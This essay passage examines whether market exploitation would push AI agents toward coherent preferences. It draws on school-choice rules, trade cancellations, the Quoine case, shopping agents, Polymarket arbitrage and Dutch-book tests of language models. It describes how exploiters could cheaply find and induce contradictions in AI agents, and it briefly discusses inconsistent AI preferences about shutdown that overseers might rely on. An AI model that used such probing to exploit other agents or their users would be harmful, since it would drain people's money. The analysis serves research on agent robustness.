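From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 students to public schools under a rule that was not strategy-proof. Each family ranked the schools. Each school first gave its seats to students who had ranked it first, in a priority order set by the district. If it had seats left, it considered students who had ranked it second, and so on.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three students and three schools that have one seat each (the names are invented). One school, Ash, gives priority to Eli, then Dana, then Fay. Another, Birch, gives priority to Fay, then Eli, then Dana. Dana and Eli understand the rule, while Fay just lists the schools in the order she likes them.

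| Student | True ranking | Place under the old rule | Place under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Eli | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Fay | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar | Birch |

If Dana ranked the schools honestly under the old rule, she would lose Birch to Eli, find Ash already taken by Fay, and end up at Cedar. So she ranks Ash first and gets the seat instead of Fay. Fay had the highest priority at Birch, but because she ranked it second, Eli already has that seat and Fay gets her last choice.

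Under the rule that replaced it, schools accept students only provisionally until the end. When a school rejects a student, she applies to the next one on her list, where she can displace anyone with lower priority. If all three rank the schools honestly, Eli first gets a provisional place at Birch and Fay gets one at Ash. Dana then displaces Fay at Ash, Fay displaces Eli at Birch, and Eli goes to Cedar. Everyone gets their second choice, and nobody could have done better by lying.

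Pathak and Sönmez prove that sophisticated students do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, provided they coordinate on the outcome that is best for them. This may explain why the leader of a group of about 180 well-informed parents spoke against the change. The group had been advising members on how to rank schools strategically. Meanwhile, nearly 20 percent of students put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 27 percent of them got none of the schools they listed.

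An honest family can still gain a place under the old rule at another's expense. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, show that when many students share the same priority, many honest students can prefer the old rule and many sophisticated ones can prefer the new one.

Fay's preferences are consistent, so the old rule penalized her for being naive, not incoherent. The new rule might also protect an incoherent family, though only by accident. A ranked list can't contain a circle, and because the family submits the whole list at once, nobody can charge it a fee for each switch from one school to another. But a family with circular preferences has to break the circle somewhere to fill in the form, and where it does so may affect which school it gets.

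### Canceling mistaken trades

Stock markets protect traders after the fact by canceling some trades. Under *11891. General*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, a trade is clearly erroneous when it has an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets numerical limits for trades made away from the exchanges. Outside normal hours, these are usually 20 percent from the last sale price for shares up to $25, 10 percent for shares up to $50, and 6 percent for more expensive ones. If a share last sold for $40, an official can cancel an evening trade at $44 or more, or at $36 or less, usually within 30 minutes of learning about it.

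During normal hours, automatic price bands are supposed to stop trades too far from recent prices, so officials review far fewer trades afterward. MIAX (2022), an exchange operator, explained that traders wanted more certainty that trades inside the bands would stand. Nasdaq warned in an older guide that a firm's claim to have made a mistake might not be enough to cancel a trade.

These rules catch large errors but not money pumps. Suppose a trader keeps selling someone a $40 share for $40.40 and buying it back for $40. Every trade is within 1 percent of the market price, so none qualifies for cancellation, and after 100 rounds the trader has made $40.

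Even large errors don't always qualify for cancellation. On June 3, 2024, a technical fault made shares in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway appear to fall from over $620,000 to $185. Fortune (2024) reports that the New York Stock Exchange canceled all trades at or below $603,718.30, so nobody could keep shares worth $3 million that they had bought for $925. But the apparent crash also led customers of the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers to place buy orders, and some went through at much higher prices when trading resumed. According to The Wealth Advisor, the exchange refused to cancel those trades. Interactive Brokers (2024) reports taking over most of them from its customers and losing about $48 million.

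### Ether at 250 times the market price

Courts can also cancel trades, but they may be reluctant to cancel trades made by computers. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which stopped placing new orders. Six days later, hardly any orders were left. Based on those few orders, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

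That price came from the trading firm B2C2. Its program normally based its prices on other traders' orders, but when there were too few, it used a default price of 10 bitcoins per ether. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although under its terms completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

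Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and took unfair advantage. These rules were hard to apply because no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

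Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so it could only carry out decisions that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had already made. The judges asked whether he had written it knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and intending to profit from that. Anything he learned before the trades would also have counted, so B2C2 could have lost if he had noticed Quoine's fault and left the program running to take advantage.

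The judges accepted that he had done neither. He had included a fallback price mainly to keep the program working in an empty market and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought such a trade unlikely, hadn't considered what might happen to borrowers, and didn't know about the fault. The majority also held that the buyers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for canceling the trades.

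The dissenting judge wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and argued that the court should have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances. In the judge's view, he would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. The judge pointed out that when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

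The majority's test is stricter for someone who deliberately writes a program to exploit other people's mistakes. But it wouldn't help the fruit trader's customer, which isn't mistaken about the price of any swap. It may also be hard to apply to an exploiter that finds weaknesses through practice, as KataGo's attackers did, because its programmer may not know what it has found. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for such programs.

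In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a basis for their own laws. One provision stops a party from relying on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. The provision might cover a money pump, since few people would expect their agent to pay three cents and end up with the same apple it started with.

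### AI shoppers in late 2026

Laws against deceptive selling target false claims, like the invented reviews for the $6 candle. They offer little protection against a trader who tells no lies. A judge acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers, for instance, because she found no material misrepresentation in their scheme to bait trading bots.

A shopping agent may also be built to serve the seller. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher argue that consumers need updated laws because AI agents can steer consumers' choices and increase their spending. They note that the software company Salesforce advertises agents that can "effortlessly upsell". They also warn of undisclosed conflicts of interest, which could harm even shoppers with entirely consistent preferences.

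Some retailers keep outside agents away. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent in September and is suing the AI company Perplexity over another. Gap and Coach let agents look at products but not buy them, while Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents. Blocking an agent prevents it from losing money in that shop, but also from finding a bargain there, and an agent that can visit fewer shops gets less of the protection that competition can provide. Retailers also have their own commercial reasons for these limits, and Amazon's chief executive has indicated that the company could work with outside agents on the right terms.

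Retailers and payment companies also want to know whose agent they are dealing with. Skyfire, for example, is developing a system that verifies agents and checks that customers have authorized their purchases. This helps against impostors and stolen accounts, but an authorized agent can still make a bad purchase. Verification might even help an exploiter recognize an agent whose weaknesses he already knows.

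Another safeguard is to let the user approve or reject each payment. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Link, a digital wallet that does this and gives the agent a one-time card number. A user who had to approve all three of the fruit trader's swaps would probably notice that the agent was buying back its own apple. Approval is less useful when a purchase looks reasonable by itself, because the user may not know that another shop was cheaper.

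Having to approve every purchase also defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Drecksler reports in *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* that Stripe plans to let users set spending limits or allow purchases without approval. A spending limit protects against every kind of exploitation, but only by capping the loss. With a $5 limit, the fruit trader could still make 500 swaps.

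### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

American Express has gone furthest in promising to cover agents' errors. In April 2026, it announced that it would start protecting customers from charges caused by registered agents' mistakes. The terms in *The next generation of commerce* limit this protection to cards issued in the United States and require the agent to have sent the company a record, confirmed by the customer, of what the customer wanted to buy. Eligible errors include purchases that differ from that record.

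Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for under $100. If the agent buys size 8, the protection could apply. If it pays $99 for size 9 shoes that another shop sells for $70, it has done what the customer asked, so the purchase doesn't depart from the record. An exploiter who stays within the customer's instructions could keep the profit.

Stripe promises less. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* make users responsible for what they buy, although separate terms apply to some purchases by agents. Its *Link Purchase Protections* are free for Americans who buy from eligible merchants. The advertised benefits include price protection, free returns, and cover for loss, theft or damage. These are mostly for ordinary shopping problems, but a free return would also undo an agent's foolish purchase.

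According to NDTV Profit, Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do. The same mistake by the same agent could therefore cost its user the full price in one place and nothing in another.

### Does protection keep inconsistent agents going?

The argument that incoherent agents will disappear assumes that their losses fall on someone who can change or replace them. Protection reduces that person's incentive to do so. If an agent loses $3,000 a year because one counterparty in ten exploits it, and removing the inconsistency would cost $1,000, the user should pay to remove it. But if a card company refunded 90 percent of the losses, the user would lose only $300 a year and might reasonably keep the agent as it is.

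The other $2,700 doesn't disappear, however, and the card company may be better at finding the problem. If a flaw costs 10,000 users $3 each, many won't notice and hardly any will investigate. A company that refunds them all loses $30,000 and receives 10,000 reports of the same mistake. American Express would also have a record of what each customer wanted and could compare it with what the agent bought. It could pass this information to developers, or refuse to register agents that made too many errors. Refunds could therefore lead to faster repairs than leaving users to bear the small losses themselves.

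NDTV Profit reports that shopping agents from 12 AI laboratories failed in about 43 percent of runs in a test by Visa. In more than half the failures, the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's stated requirements.

Developers will mostly fix what people report. If users get refunds for purchases that depart from their instructions, developers have a reason to make agents follow instructions more closely. An agent could follow instructions perfectly and still have circular preferences among the products that fit them. Safeguards that prevent losses altogether may produce no reports. If an agent never completes a cycle of swaps because its user rejects the last one, it may complete the cycle once the user stops checking.

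Leaving people to bear their own losses doesn't guarantee that they will fix a fault in time either. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. The losses of more than $460 million brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC, the American financial regulator, found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the markets opened that morning, and that nobody had acted on them.

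## Will markets full of AI agents contain the exploiters the argument needs?

A commenter on Elliott Thornley's post about coherence theorems asked who would money-pump a superintelligence, since most money pumps look contrived without an adversary. Bales gives four conditions that make such exploitation likely: other agents must know the system's preferences, and some of them must want to take advantage, have access to the relevant goods, and be able to carry out the trades.

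Some markets already contain automated traders that constantly search for anything they can profit from. Whether this would push AI agents toward coherence depends on what the traders exploit.

### Inconsistent prices on Polymarket

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people can trade YES shares, which pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and their YES shares cost 35, 30 and 30 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 95 cents and is certain to get $1 back.

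*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 trades, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total. Some accounts traded so often that they were probably bots. In one extreme case, a trader bought YES and NO shares in the same event for under two cents each and made almost $59,000.

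Prices can be inconsistent even if every trader's beliefs are coherent. Suppose Ann sells the 35-cent share because she gives that candidate a 30 percent chance. Ben and Cal sell the two 30-cent shares because each gives his candidate a 25 percent chance. Each of the three expects to gain five cents on average, and each may have coherent beliefs. But they disagree, and together they are certain to lose five cents to anyone who buys all three shares.

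The arbitrageur is exploiting the crowd's inconsistency, as someone might exploit a company board whose votes form a cycle. Ann can't avoid the loss by becoming more coherent, because she is already coherent. If a single AI agent set the prices for all three candidates, the agent itself would be inconsistent and would bear the loss.

Researchers disagree about how much money this arbitrage makes. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 for the same year. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades an account made within about an hour, and included groups that skipped unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues counted only complete sets of shares bought within ten minutes, and shares a trader exchanged through a special Polymarket feature within seconds of buying them. They also left out trades that paired YES and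 NO shares in a single event, which made up $10.6 million of the earlier estimate. Their figure is closer to measuring riskless arbitrage, since prices can move a lot in an hour.

The special feature shows why it matters whether exploiters can carry out the trades. NO shares in the first two candidates pay $2 in total if the third candidate wins and $1 otherwise. A dollar plus a YES share in the third candidate pays the same. Polymarket lets traders swap the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share immediately, but not the other way round. If the two NO shares cost more than the dollar and the YES share, a trader who wants to profit from the difference usually has to tie up money until the result is known.

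In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction that the feature supports and 2,098 in the other direction. The typical profit from each use of the feature fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to about eight cents by early 2026, probably partly because more traders were competing.

Other mispricings were also brief or small. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 75 million snapshots of prices for 173 basketball games. Only seven times did a YES and a NO share in the same event together cost less than $1 during a game, typically for under four seconds. (The snapshots were several seconds apart, so they may have missed shorter episodes.)

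Prices in linked markets were inconsistent more often, in 290 episodes. For example, a bet that a team would win might cost less than a bet that it would win by at least two points. But in most of these episodes only about 15 shares were available on average, so at the typical return of 1 percent, a trader would have made about 15 cents.

### Bots that watch for trades

The sandwich bots described earlier watch Ethereum's public queue of pending trades. A pending trade shows what its sender wants to buy and usually the highest price she will pay. The bot can therefore calculate how far to push the price up without making her trade fail. Anyone can buy the same tokens, so the bot can use this information to exploit her.

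*There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes how bots on networks without a public queue study recent transactions and send large numbers of trial trades, most of which find no opportunity, in the hope that a few will make a profit.

Sandwich attacks are common even against users who have some protection. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counts 28 million of them on the Solana network between July 2023 and June 2026, or more than 25,000 a day. The 8,631 bots responsible made about $345 million after fees, or $12 per attack. Solana has no public queue, but it sends pending trades to the computers that will soon add them to the record. The paper also reports evidence that some of these computers, and later some trading apps, were exposing users' trades.

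Where bots can't see pending trades, they do much less harm. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent attackers on two of the six networks they studied. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that on networks with hidden queues, most apparent sandwiches were accidents that typically lost the bot a little money. On the network Base, though, some bots exploited traders whose behavior was so predictable that the bots didn't need to see their trades in advance.

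Ethereum traders have increasingly hidden their trades. The share sent through the public queue fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to below 20 percent by mid-2026. Even so, *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024. These attacks cost the victims about $409,000, and one address suffered 28 of them.

These attacks all work on victims with consistent preferences, and hiding a trade protects its sender without changing what she wants. So although these markets have plenty of exploiters with the motive, access and skill that Bales's argument requires, so far they mostly make money in ways that don't depend on inconsistent preferences.

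Existing trading bots could adapt if incoherent AI agents entered their markets. A bot that already sends out trial trades could offer an agent a series of swaps, record which ones it accepts, and look for a circle of swaps that leads the agent back to what it started with.

### Finding contradictions cheaply

Exploiters may not have to search for long. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's return was to fall within certain ranges the next day. They then had a computer find the most profitable Dutch book against the answers:

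Profit = max over *b* of [ min over ω of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and bᵢ is the size of the bet on that event (negative for a bet against it). Mᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The bets can add up to at most $1. The computer searches for the bets with the best worst-case result, and if that result is a profit, the arbitrageur can't lose.

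In one case, a model gave a 40 percent chance of a small fall in the stock and a 38.33 percent chance of a small rise, but an 81.67 percent chance of one or the other. An arbitrageur could buy a $1 bet on the fall and a $1 bet on the rise from the model for a total of 78.33 cents, then sell it a $1 bet on either for 81.67 cents. He would make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did, or about 1.1 cents for each of the three $1 bets.

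The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The bets were hypothetical, as they were for the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested.

The search took only 14 questions per stock because an arbitrageur can work out from logic which probabilities have to add up. The exploiter in an earlier example had no idea where to look, so he needed up to 4,950 comparisons to find one circle among 100 goods. Each of the 14 questions also went to a fresh session, so the model couldn't check its answer against the others. When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 at once, the contradictions almost disappeared.

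An exploiter might also create contradictions. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the request included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Some remarks increased the guaranteed profit available to an exploiter about tenfold. A trader could make such remarks to an AI agent without lying, so this could be exploitation in the narrow sense.

### Many copies, one flaw

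When Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time in 95 percent of cases. Its contradictions were therefore mostly stable, and an exploiter who found one could expect to find it in other copies of the model.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to find a flaw in an AI agent, and each copy of the agent loses five cents before its user or a spending limit stops the trades. Exploiting one copy would be pointless, but exploiting a million would bring in $50,000. A way of exploiting one agent's inconsistency may be too specific to work on many different agents, but that matters less if a million agents are the same model.

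Several things could limit an exploiter's profit from a flaw that copies of a model share. The copies work for different users with different instructions, and if a remark about a phone battery can change a model's answers, those differences might too. The developer can also fix every copy with one update, and other exploiters may find the same flaw and compete for the profit.

Bales mentions in a footnote that exploitation might become more likely if an adversary got hold of an AI system's source code. The same is true of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone with the weights could run the model privately and test millions of offers without alerting anyone. Anyone can download the weights of open models like GPT-OSS-120B.

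### Easier ways to make money

Even if exploiters can find contradictions easily, they may make more money in other ways. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis in which Mitts and Ofir flagged about $143 million of Polymarket profits as likely to come from inside information. That is more than three times the larger estimate of arbitrage profits, though the periods differ and suspicious betting patterns don't prove that traders had inside information.

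In April 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about a military operation to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that he made 13 trades. An arbitrageur earning eight cents per trade would need about five million trades to make as much.

Being coherent brings less benefit because exploiters have other options. Bales concludes that this benefit is probably smaller than the drawbacks of full immunity described earlier. He allows that one drawback, the loss of other improvements, might disappear if developers had enough resources to improve everything at once.

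He also suggests that greater intelligence could make an agent easier to exploit. Many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, perhaps because their preferences are simpler. An animal that judges food only by size has far fewer chances to contradict itself than a shopper who also considers taste, price and origin.

Bales's comparison is a convincing argument against full immunity, but developers can fix some flaws and leave others. A developer should fix a flaw that costs $20,000 to repair if exploiters are taking $50,000 a year through it, but can leave alone a flaw that nobody can profit from. Developers who reasoned this way would produce agents that were coherent only where exploiters had attacked them.

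### Coherent everywhere, or only under attack?

The commenter on Thornley's post asked whether a system that learned to avoid exploitation in financial markets would have to extend the lesson to all its preferences.

Much of the evidence so far suggests that being exploited for one kind of incoherence wouldn't make an agent coherent in general. People who lost money on long shots learned to lower their prices for long shots. Correcting a language model's forecasts on some kinds of question didn't reliably make it consistent on others, and the Go program KataGo learned to defend the particular rings of stones it had lost. On Polymarket, prices were much more consistent in the direction where traders could easily exploit errors. Bales notes that a trained system might approximate an expected utility maximizer only in situations that resemble its training.

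On the other hand, a general solution may be cheaper than many small ones. If each repair costs $20,000 and a method that makes an agent consistent about everything costs $2 million, the general method costs less once there are more than 100 flaws to fix. Exploiters might push developers past that number, because they will look for new flaws after each repair. Money also connects otherwise unrelated goods, so an agent with consistent preferences about stocks can still lose dollars through inconsistent preferences about freight.

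Developers could also do the exploiting themselves. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training signal. Because this profit can be calculated without knowing what happened, developers could train a model on almost any set of related questions, including ones about the distant future. The model might learn to consider related events before answering, roughly as it did when it saw all 14 questions together. Agents could then become coherent in areas where no outside exploiter had attacked them.

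Another reply to the commenter was that the prediction never required perfect coherence, only enough that people can't rely on an AI system's inconsistencies, for example to shut it down. This claim is more plausible, but it matters a lot which inconsistencies remain. Traders who want money will attack an agent's preferences about things they can buy and sell. They have no obvious reason to attack its preferences about being shut down, so those preferences might stay as inconsistent as before. People trying to control the system would have a reason to look for inconsistencies there, and the system might become more consistent in response.

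### How to tell the difference

An experiment could test how far coherence spreads. Researchers could train an agent against exploiters who trade only freight contracts, and then test its preferences about something unrelated, such as vacations:

| Observation after training | If coherence stays local | If coherence becomes general |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions about freight | Rarer | Rarer |
| Contradictions about vacations | As common as before | Rarer |
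| Cost of finding a new flaw in an untrained area | About the same | Higher |
| Freight questions with new irrelevant remarks | Contradictions may return | Contradictions stay rare |

The researchers would need a second copy of the agent that got the same amount of ordinary practice without exploiters, because an agent might become more consistent just by getting better at its job. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate.

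The tests would also have to require an answer to every question, because otherwise an agent that had learned to refuse suspicious offers could look consistent. Researchers should check the answers' accuracy as well, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow is still coherent.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a contradiction. Bales points out that any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility if the agent's preferences can depend on anything. Perhaps the fruit trader's customer wanted a quince at the time of the first offer, a pear at the second and an apple at the third. Then it spent its three cents on getting what it wanted each time. To count its trades as evidence of incoherence, researchers would have to assume that it doesn't care when it gets each fruit.
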